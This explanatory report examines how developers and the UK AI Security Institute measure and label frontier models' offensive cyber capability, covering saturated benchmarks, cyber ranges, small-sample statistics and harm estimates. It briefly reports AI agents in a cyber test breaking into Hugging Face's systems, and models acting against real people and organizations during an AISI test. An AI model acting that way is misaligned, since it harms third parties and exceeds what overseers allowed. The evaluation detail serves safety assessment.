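A test is saturated when the best models get almost everything right, so their scores no longer show which is more capable. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, as an indicator of risk because the best models score about 93% on it.

AISI's narrow tasks have a similar problem. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit, so the test could not measure how much longer a task would have to be before the model began to fail.

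A test is contaminated when a model has seen the answers, usually in its training data. Benchmarks built from disclosed vulnerabilities can be contaminated because researchers often publish explanations of how the flaws work. A model with internet access might also look up the answers during the test.

noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's results, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Contamination could explain the gap, but the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit. To separate the two explanations, testers would need old and new flaws of equal difficulty.

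Each way of reducing contamination creates another problem for comparison. If a benchmark changes every few months, its successive scores come from different tasks. If the tasks are kept private, as AISI does with its narrow suite, outsiders can't repeat the test.

### The UK AI Security Institute's ranges

TLO has about 20 computers in four connected sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI built a route through the network. There are no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalties for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that a model that completes TLO can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company networks once it has access. These are easier targets than the "reasonably hardened" ones in OpenAI's High threshold or the fully patched network in Meta's.

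The table below combines results from AISI's reports, the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, and the paper by Anterola and colleagues. The budget was 100 million tokens unless the table gives a different one.

| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Attempts that completed TLO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15, of which 5 had the full budget |
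| GPT-5.3-Codex | About 11 | 0 of 10, of which 5 had the full budget |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 or 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models in the July 2026 assessment (unnamed) | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

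Anterola and colleagues list two completions for GPT-5.5, a figure from OpenAI's report on the model, while AISI gives three. They also combine figures from two versions of Mythos Preview, listing an average of 22 steps and six completions. The version that averaged 22 steps completed the range three times. AISI warns that results can change meaningfully with a later version of the same model, so a model's name alone isn't enough to identify what the testers ran.

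AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and did not complete the range, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The later version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

By December 2026, AISI had also published results from a much harder cyber range, a network with stronger security controls and no planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off.

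Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its runs that finished. Each success took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

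The range went from unsolved to saturated the first time AISI tested these models on it, though AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer. Both models succeeded on every attempt, so they can no longer be compared by success rate, but they can still be compared by time and cost.

### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. The usual exact method, Clopper–Pearson, sets the ends of that range at the rates where the result would become surprising.

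Suppose a model fails all ten attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. The upper limit of the interval is the rate at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.31

For two successes in ten, the lower limit is the success rate at which two or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, about 0.03. The upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time, about 0.56. The same method gives the other intervals below.

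| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 to 0.52 | Claude Opus 4.5 on TLO, full budget |
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.31 | Claude Opus 4.6 on TLO |
| 1 of 10 | 0.003 to 0.45 | Kimi K3 on TLO |
| 2 of 10 | 0.03 to 0.56 | GPT-5.5 on TLO (lower count) |
| 3 of 10 | 0.07 to 0.65 | Mythos Preview on TLO, first version |
| 6 of 10 | 0.26 to 0.88 | Mythos Preview on TLO, later version |
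| 12 of 12 | 0.74 to 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |

Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on TLO as below 0.05. All three models failed every attempt, but there were too few attempts to rule out a true rate several times higher than 0.05. By this method, a model would have to fail 72 times in a row before the upper limit on its success rate fell below 0.05.

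A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time, because 0.95¹⁰ is 0.60. Even a model that succeeds 20% of the time will fail all ten in about one test out of nine. A company that treats ten failures as proof that a model can't do a task will often be wrong about models that succeed only occasionally.

Unreliable models can still be useful to attackers because attackers can keep trying. Irregular measures this with cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $85 and works 5% of the time, a success costs about $1,700 on average. That would be cheap for a criminal who expects a large ransom, but failed attempts on a real network might alert defenders.

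Small samples also make it hard to rank models. GPT-5.5 completed TLO twice, and the later version of Mythos Preview completed it six times. If the two models were equally good at TLO, the chance of a gap at least that large would be 17% by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. For the two versions of Mythos Preview, with three and six completions, the chance would be 37%. The later version is probably better, since it also completed Cooling Tower for the first time, but the TLO completions alone are weak evidence of that.

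Larger gaps are more informative. If Kimi K3 and the US model with seven completions were equally good, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time.

The average number of steps completed helps too, because it counts progress in failed attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Opus 4.5 averaged 11, although neither ever finished. But the steps are not equally difficult, and a model can get stuck on the same step in every attempt. AISI notes that it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for that step or because it lost track of a long plan.

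More attempts would narrow the intervals slowly. With 24 successes in 40 attempts, the interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.75, about half as wide as with 6 successes in 10. At $85 an attempt, 40 attempts on a range like TLO would cost about $3,400 in model use. A company deciding whether to release a major model could easily afford that, though AISI points out that costs add up across many tasks and models.

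These intervals account only for chance. They are valid only if every attempt has the same probability of success and the testers count every attempt. GPT-6 Astra's record of 11 out of 11 on Zero Energy leaves out the runs that didn't finish, some of which might have failed. The intervals also don't account for a poor harness or a small token budget, which can reduce the chance of success on every attempt. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

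### Counting discovered flaws by severity

Another way to measure a model's cyber capability is to count the vulnerabilities it finds in real software. Nobody planted these flaws for a test, and a zero-day has no published answer that the model could have memorized.

The total number of vulnerabilities found still depends on what counts as a discovery. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a system of AI agents that searched open-source software and reported 203 confirmed zero-days and 118 CVEs. A rival that reported 150 CVEs would rank behind TitanCA if compared with its zero-day count, but ahead if compared with its CVE count.

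Counts by severity also depend on who scores the vulnerabilities, because scorers disagree. A different answer to one scoring question can move a flaw out of the Critical band, so two developers whose models found the same flaws could publish different numbers of critical ones.

A developer may ask the model to rate the severity of its own discoveries, because there are too many for people to score. These ratings could be too high, since the older models that Feng and colleagues tested tended to overrate severity.

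Developers can check such ratings by asking security experts to score a sample. But high agreement overall doesn't guarantee an accurate count of critical flaws, because critical flaws may be rare. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws, of which experts would call 50 critical. Suppose also that the model agrees with the experts 90% of the time about whether a flaw is critical, both for those 50 and for the other 950:

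- It correctly labels 45 of the 50 as critical.
- It wrongly labels 95 of the other 950 as critical.
- It reports 140 critical flaws, nearly three times the experts' total.

A developer could avoid this problem by publishing the agreement rate for each severity band. It should also choose the sample at random and hide the model's rating from the experts until they have given their own, since seeing a rating of Critical might influence them. Ideally, two experts would score each flaw independently. If they agreed only 70% of the time, a model that agreed with one of them 70% of the time would be about as consistent as a human scorer.

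## How developers decide that a model has reached a tier

Someone at the developer has to judge whether a model's test scores match the sentence or two of wording that defines a tier's threshold. Developers publish part of their reasoning in a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and safeguards, or in a separate risk report.

### OpenAI's path to Critical

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results. According to the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first models OpenAI released under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, the group found that neither model reached High in cybersecurity.

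In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model that it "treated as" High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.5 Instant later became the first Instant model it treated this way, according to its system card. By August, OpenAI had also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the next model, Astra, which was still in development, had reached Critical. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, increased protection of the model's weights and began monitoring every use in which Astra could act as an agent.

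OpenAI was already tightening its controls because agents taking one of its cyber tests had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. The Critical assessment therefore explains only part of Astra's delay.

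On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The framework allows the release of a model that meets this threshold if the company's leaders judge the safeguards sufficient, which they did after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group.

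Many of the safeguards began with the August statement. If OpenAI had waited until it was sure, it would have spent another 25 days developing a possibly Critical model under weaker controls.

OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to extend it to verified defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit under ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Astra is in the same tier in both cases, so the tier is a poor guide to how much help a particular user can get.

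### The evidence for Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) combines automated tests, assessments by the company's experts and outside tests by Irregular. The table compares some of Astra's results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing programs without their source code (solved within four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking into software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
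| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws in real products | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Irregular: long attack scenarios solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI discounted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench because of possible contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded by recalling a different one. On a version rebuilt with 20 newer flaws, Astra did much better than Sol and found two zero-days during the test.

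The most direct evidence came from a test in which OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, both widely used and hardened. They gave it a goal, the source code and standard research tools. They could intervene for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra produced a working exploit for the operating system within 12 hours. Its first successful browser exploit took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the test version lacked some of the real product's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

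The Critical threshold has two alternative conditions, and OpenAI does not say which one Astra met. OpenAI's evidence mostly concerns the condition about zero-day exploits. The table below compares the wording of that condition with the published evidence.

| Wording | Published evidence | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Working exploits in both expert tests and in Irregular's | Very little |
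| "all severity levels" | Irregular called some of the flaws severe | Whether the model must also exploit minor flaws |
| "many" critical systems | Two targets in the expert tests; browsers, phones and cloud databases in Irregular's | How many systems are enough |
| "hardened" | OpenAI called both its targets hardened; Irregular saw no success against "fully hardened targets" | Whether hardened means fully hardened |
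| "without human intervention" | Experts offered no ideas but did ask for the second browser attempt | Whether that request was an intervention |

OpenAI's verdict is reasonable because its tests set only a lower bound on what Astra can do, though a strict assessor could leave the model at High on this evidence. AISI separately found that Astra solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run, which also supports the view that the model can attack well-defended networks.

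OpenAI published no pass mark for any of its cyber tests. For biology, it compares Astra's scores with numerical marks, such as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Without an equivalent for cyber, outsiders can't tell which results would have kept Astra at High.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google's alert threshold gives early warning that a model is approaching the critical capability level. In 2024, Google DeepMind planned to run its tests each time a model's effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of further training. Models could improve between tests, so the alert had to come early enough to leave a safety margin.

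The cyber assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) used two sets of challenges. One tests individual skills, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. The other simulates complete attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had met the alert threshold but not reached the critical level.

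The scoring was generous to the model. Testers made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. They also counted two challenges that Gemini 3 Pro had solved through unintended shortcuts, because experts thought it could probably have solved them without the shortcuts. This makes the score of zero on complete attacks more convincing, although Google DeepMind called those results preliminary.

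The tests measure a model's skill, but the critical level depends on how much harm the model would add. Google DeepMind connects the two by estimating how much a model would reduce the cost of an attack. It studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases. For each attack, one or two experts estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. If writing an exploit accounts for $200,000 of a $1 million attack, a model that automates half of that work cuts the total cost by 10%.

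The report's cyber section doesn't specify how large a reduction would put a model at the critical level. Google DeepMind's cybersecurity experts review the results and decide. Outside testers, whom the report doesn't name, also examined the model, and Google DeepMind's team judged their findings consistent with its own.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also met the alert threshold without reaching the critical level, according to its model card as quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks AI companies' documents. The card reports that the model has more cyber capability than Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the first to meet the alert threshold, so by then the threshold no longer separated Google's newer models from its older ones. Whether a model had reached the critical level depended on the harder challenges and the experts' judgement.

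Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again assesses cyber capabilities against the critical level and includes independent outside testing.

Google also restricted Carbon, a later Gemini 4 model. On 29 October, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that only vetted cyber defenders could use it at first. Twelve days later, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google had opened it to paying developers and businesses. Such a restriction doesn't reveal a model's tier, as Anthropic's recent releases illustrate.

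### Anthropic's restrictions without a threshold

Two months after Anthropic removed the cyber category from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it withheld a model with strong hacking skills from general release.

That model was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) calls it "very capable" at cybersecurity and confirms that only a small set of outside customers could use it. The update does not place the model in a cyber tier. It examines whether Mythos Preview might take harmful actions on its own and excludes intentional misuse. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

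A blog post titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's pre-release tests of a later model, Mythos 5, found a large advance in offensive cyber ability. The company published the evidence, started a project called Glasswing to help secure critical software, and kept the model from general release until it had built stronger safeguards. It then released Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but blocks more requests. Mythos 5 remained available by invitation only.

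Anthropic could therefore act on the evidence without first deciding what "hardened" means. However, its policy doesn't specify a level of cyber ability at which it would have to take the same action again. The policy also has no label that outsiders could compare with OpenAI's Critical tier.

Cyber evidence still affected one of Anthropic's formal ratings. According to the blog post, the company's August report raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", mainly because AISI discovered that models had acted against real people and organizations during a test. Anthropic chose the higher rating even though it acknowledged that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

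### Why the same evidence can produce different labels

The three companies' documents contain several different kinds of verdict.

| Verdict | What the developer is asserting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Meets" or "reaches" | It believes the model has the ability | Astra at Critical, 1 September |
| "Cannot rule out" | The evidence doesn't exclude the ability | Astra at Critical, 7 August |
| "Treated as" | It is applying the tier's safeguards, even if it isn't sure they are needed | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at High |
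| Expert judgement | Specialists have weighed all the evidence without a published pass mark | Gemini 3 Pro, critical level not reached |

Expert judgement can lead to any of the other verdicts. "Meets" and "cannot rule out" differ in how sure the developer has to be.

Suppose two companies examine the same evidence and agree that there is a 30% chance that a model has reached a tier. Company A reports that a model has reached a tier only when it thinks this is more likely than not, so it reports that this model has not reached it. Company B reports that it can't rule a tier out whenever the chance is above 5%, so it reports that it can't rule this one out.

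Company C chooses the option with the lower expected loss. It estimates the loss from unnecessary safeguards at 1 unit and the loss from missing safeguards at 20. Given a 0.3 probability that the model has reached the tier, leaving the safeguards out has an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6, while adding them has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Company C therefore treats the model as having reached the tier. With these estimates, it would do so at any probability above 1 in 21, or about 5%.

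All three companies have the same opinion of the model. Company C's rule is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but its label would mislead someone who took it as a measurement of ability. The developers don't publish probabilities like these, so outsiders can't convert one company's verdict into another's.

Developers also differ in how sure they must be before reporting that a model has not reached a tier. When Company A reports this, the chance that the model has reached the tier could be as high as 50%, compared with 5% or less for Company B. Google DeepMind, whose rule is closer to Company B's, allows for a safety margin. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached the critical level, it formally designates the model as having reached that level and adds safeguards accordingly.

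OpenAI's wording can vary even within one document. In the summary of its Astra assessment, OpenAI says the model "reaches" High for biological and chemical risks. In the detailed section, it says that it is treating Astra as High as a precaution and that laboratory studies may change the conclusion. Someone who read only the summary would think OpenAI was more certain than it was.

A label can also change because the developer has changed its rule. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered Google DeepMind's alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company then revised its framework to focus more directly on expected harm, and Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the alert under the new version, even though its scores had improved significantly on one biology benchmark and showed no significant change on another. The new rule may be better, but the two results aren't directly comparable.

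A finding of "cannot rule out" is also often temporary. OpenAI changed it to "meets" for Astra after further tests. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's critical level for weapons, but concluded after further analysis that the model had not. Anyone comparing the two companies' labels would need to know how far each investigation had got.

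### When a competitor has already released a similar model

OpenAI and Google can take competitors' models into account after assessing their own. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can adjust its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

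Google makes the comparison when it judges whether a release is acceptable. Neither company's clause changes which tier a model has reached. Amazon's baseline can include competitors' models, so a competitor's release can change whether Amazon's model crosses the threshold.

If developers judge a model by the risk it adds to that of models already released, the decision depends on the order of releases. Suppose that releasing either of two models with weak safeguards would add $10 billion a year to expected harm, but releasing both would add only $11 billion, because most attackers need only one. The second company to release would then add only $1 billion, so it could pass a test of added risk that the first would fail, even though the models are equally dangerous.

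This can get worse if each company assumes that the other will release anyway, because each can then count its own contribution as $1 billion, although together they add $11 billion. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far it can relax its safeguards, but it can relax them further if the other developer's safeguards are weaker.

OpenAI based Astra's release on the strength of its safeguards and did not cite competitors' models in its release announcements. To use the clause, it would have had to show that another company's model was similarly capable, which can be hard to do. For example, the blog post on Anthropic's risk report describes the openly available GLM 5.3 as being as capable as the restricted Mythos 5, but that is its author's opinion. AISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 matched one Claude model on narrow tasks and an older one on cyber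 ranges. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards could choose the tests that made its competitor look stronger.

### Sharp boundaries and interested raters

Experience with CVSS suggested that a wide tier would give very different models the same label, and the public record supports this. Google gave both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro the verdict "alert threshold met, critical level not reached", although the first solved 6 of 12 hard challenges and the second solved 11. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it describes as its fastest and most cost-efficient model, as High. OpenAI also strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch, so two models labelled High did not necessarily have the same protections.

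There is less evidence that small differences change the label of a model close to a boundary. Astra moved up a tier after a large improvement, solving more than twice as many of Irregular's real-product challenges as Sol. The closest example is the browser test. If OpenAI's experts had stopped after Astra's first success, they would have had an exploit for a version of the browser that didn't have all the usual protections, which is weaker evidence that Astra can attack a hardened target. Another 12 hours of testing strengthened the case for Critical, though OpenAI might have reached the same verdict without it.

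A "cannot rule out" standard lets a developer start safeguards before it is certain that a model has reached a tier. But the developer must then set another threshold for how much doubt is enough to start them.

Experience with CVSS also suggested that developers and independent assessors would differ most on points that outsiders can't check. Astra partly fits this. OpenAI reported success against two hardened targets, while Irregular reported none against fully hardened ones. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the names and configurations of its targets, since those systems might still be vulnerable, but without these details outsiders can't judge how well protected the targets were.

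OpenAI and Irregular used different targets and conditions, so the difference is not evidence of bias. OpenAI gave Astra web access and let it run up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested without public internet access. Irregular did not publish a tier of its own, so it can't be said to have disagreed with OpenAI's tier.

OpenAI chose the higher tier on evidence that a strict assessor might have found insufficient, and Anthropic raised a risk rating further than its own arguments required. These cases therefore don't show that developers consistently rate their models too low to avoid the cost of safeguards. Both decisions could reflect caution, but a Critical label can also help advertise a powerful model, and the published documents aren't enough to tell these motives apart.

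### Agreement on tiers has not been measured

There appears to be no public case of two independent teams applying the same thresholds to the same model and each assigning it a tier, so agreement between raters on cyber tiers seems not to have been measured. Several studies have measured rater agreement for CVSS, including one in which the same people scored the same flaws nine months apart.

Outside testing is common, but an outside team can confirm every score without showing whether it would have chosen the same tier. Irregular reported how many challenges Astra solved, and OpenAI chose the tier. Google DeepMind's outside testers gave their findings to the company, whose staff decided whether the model had reached the critical level. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published a joint assessment.

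OpenAI gathered more evidence about Astra between August and September, so the change from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in its two statements doesn't show how consistently it would judge the same evidence either. Google DeepMind relied on one or two experts for each attack it studied, which leaves little basis for estimating how much other experts would have disagreed.

The competitor clauses could eventually produce some of the missing data. To use its clause, OpenAI would have to decide whether another company's model had High or Critical capability by OpenAI's own definitions. If OpenAI published its decision and the other company had rated the model by the same definitions, readers could compare the two ratings.

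## Published proposals for common cyber tiers

Researchers have proposed two main ways to make developers' cyber thresholds comparable. One is to give every model the same test and set the threshold at the same result. The other is to estimate in dollars how much harm each model would add. The most detailed published proposal, by Anterola and colleagues, uses both.

They want a common minimum that still lets any company set stricter thresholds. They think a minimum is feasible at one level because they read OpenAI's High threshold and Google's single threshold as describing roughly the same harm. They don't think agreement is achievable yet at the level of OpenAI's Critical threshold, because Google and Anthropic have no equivalent.

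### Converting a threshold into expected harm

For each type of attack, the calculation is:

Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Added harm = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI

The researchers add up the results for all types of attack and multiply the total by an exposure factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 for a public API, through which anyone can send requests to the model. It is 2 for open weights, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards, and below 1 when access is restricted.

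The starting point is an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for global spending on security. The total includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

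They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, then estimate what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public API.

| Type of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
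| Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four more advanced types | About 3,300 | 2–5% | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |

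For phishing, the estimate is 80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion. All ten types total $67.9 billion a year. The first four rows, which cover lower-skilled attackers, account for $49.65 billion, or 73%. Most of the estimated harm therefore comes from a very large number of fairly small crimes, while developers' thresholds mostly describe sophisticated attacks.

The calculation counts only the extra attempts. It assumes that current attackers gain nothing from the model, so their existing attacks count equally with and without AI and cancel out. If existing phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time instead of the assumed 10%, phishing would add another $16 billion. The same change to the first six rows would raise the total from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion.

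### Which inputs are guesses

Two inputs come from outside evidence. One is the $500 billion baseline. The other is the 60% success rate against large firms, which comes from Mythos Preview's six completions in ten attempts at TLO, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated corporate network. Anterola and colleagues chose the rest, splitting the baseline so that the ten rows would add up to $500 billion and setting the number of extra attempts, the other success rates and the exposure factors by judgement. They acknowledge this and advise against using the figures for release decisions.

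Even the 60% is doubtful, because TLO has no active defenders and real companies often do. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers estimate the same success rate by multiplying the chances of completing each step of an attack, and get 8.4%. They call the sevenfold gap between the two estimates an open question. Using 8.4% would lower the total to about $52.4 billion.

The larger problem is that the total harm estimate hardly depends on the test result. By the researchers' figures, a model that never completes TLO would add $49.9 billion in harm, compared with $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, which they credit with two completions in ten attempts. The estimate therefore gives little reason to put a boundary between zero completions and one. The researchers accept this and justify the boundary separately.

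### Release conditions and the 1.5% target

The same model produces very different estimates under different release conditions:

| Release condition | Added harm a year | Range if the baseline is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
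| API for vetted users only | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion a year. To stay below that, a developer would have to cut exposure to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5%, of what it would be with a public API, so its safeguards would have to prevent about 98.5% of the added harm. Across the baseline's range alone, the 1.5% target varies from about 0.7% to 7%.

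The $1 billion threshold comes from California and New York laws, which apply it to a single incident. The estimate adds up millions of incidents over a year, so a total above $1 billion doesn't mean that a model could cause a catastrophe as those laws define it. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch and use the figure only to indicate scale. The threshold is also low, at 0.2% of the baseline, so any popular tool that made cybercrime slightly easier might exceed it.

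Vetted access falls below the $1 billion bar because of the exposure factors. The researchers assume that vetting would prevent 99.9% of the harm from the least skilled attackers and 99.5% from the next group. If about 1.7% of the harm from both groups got through, the total would pass $1 billion. Nobody has published the measurements needed to check these assumptions, such as how often identity checks accept a false applicant or how often criminals take over a vetted user's account. The conclusion about public APIs is more robust, because those estimates stay above $1 billion across the baseline's whole range.

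### The ladder of minimum tiers

The proposed tiers follow an attacker's growing independence from human help:

- At the lowest tier, a model can complete a long attack on a simulated network. The test is TLO.
- At the middle tier, it can find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. The suggested test is the full CyberGym benchmark.
- At the top tier, it can break into hardened targets from start to finish by itself.

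Only the lowest tier has a rule for deciding when a model has reached it. The researchers give no pass mark for CyberGym and no separate test for the top tier. They judge that TitanCA, the system of AI agents that searched open-source software, has reached the middle tier for such software. They base this judgment on a count of discoveries, so it doesn't show what CyberGym score would qualify.

For the lowest tier, every model would attempt TLO with a budget of 100 million tokens and the same harness. The tester would announce the number of attempts in advance and report the success rate as an interval. A model that passed would need stronger safeguards, but the result would not determine whether the company could release it.

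The proposal doesn't specify the harness or the number of attempts, which testers would have to settle before they could compare results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes TLO data from five attempts per model, using a standard harness that let the model alternate between reasoning and issuing commands, with a common set of hacking tools. AISI usually makes ten attempts.

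The researchers set the boundary at zero because no model before 2026 had completed TLO and because a yes-or-no result is harder to dispute than a chosen success rate such as 5%. They also point to April 2026, when OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, while Mythos Preview did better on TLO but crossed no threshold because Anthropic had none for cyber. Both models would have reached the common tier. However, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview more tightly than OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5, so the example is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview lacked a label than that it lacked protection.

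### Why one success always passes

To keep a model's tier from depending on one lucky attempt, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval (the range of true success rates compatible with the result) to be above zero.

This doesn't work. With one success in n attempts, the lower limit L of a 95% interval is the rate at which at least one success would occur 2.5% of the time:

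1 − (1 − L)ⁿ = 0.025, so L = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

L is 0.0025 for ten attempts and 0.000025 for 1,000. It shrinks as the number of attempts grows but stays above zero at any confidence level. With no successes, the lower limit is exactly zero, so the rule only tests whether the model succeeded at least once.

A single success, if the tester scored it correctly, shows that the model can complete TLO. But models of equal ability can fall on different sides of the boundary. The table shows the chance that a model would reach the tier.

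| True success rate | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 87% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Announcing the number of attempts in advance prevents a developer from stopping early while the results favor it, but a developer that wanted to avoid the tier could still choose a small number, such as five.

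The interval would guard against luck if its lower limit had to exceed some positive number. If that number were 5%, the rate the researchers considered and rejected, a model would need three successes in ten. Both tested versions of Mythos Preview would pass. This threshold would also produce borderline results, since GPT-5.5 would fail by OpenAI's count of two completions and pass by AISI's count of three.

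### Models that have already passed

Anterola and colleagues dated their paper 20 July 2026. Three days later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had completed TLO in one of ten attempts. Its developer, Moonshot, was about to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone download and modify it. Four closed models had already completed TLO. Assuming the harness was acceptable, all five models had reached the lowest tier.

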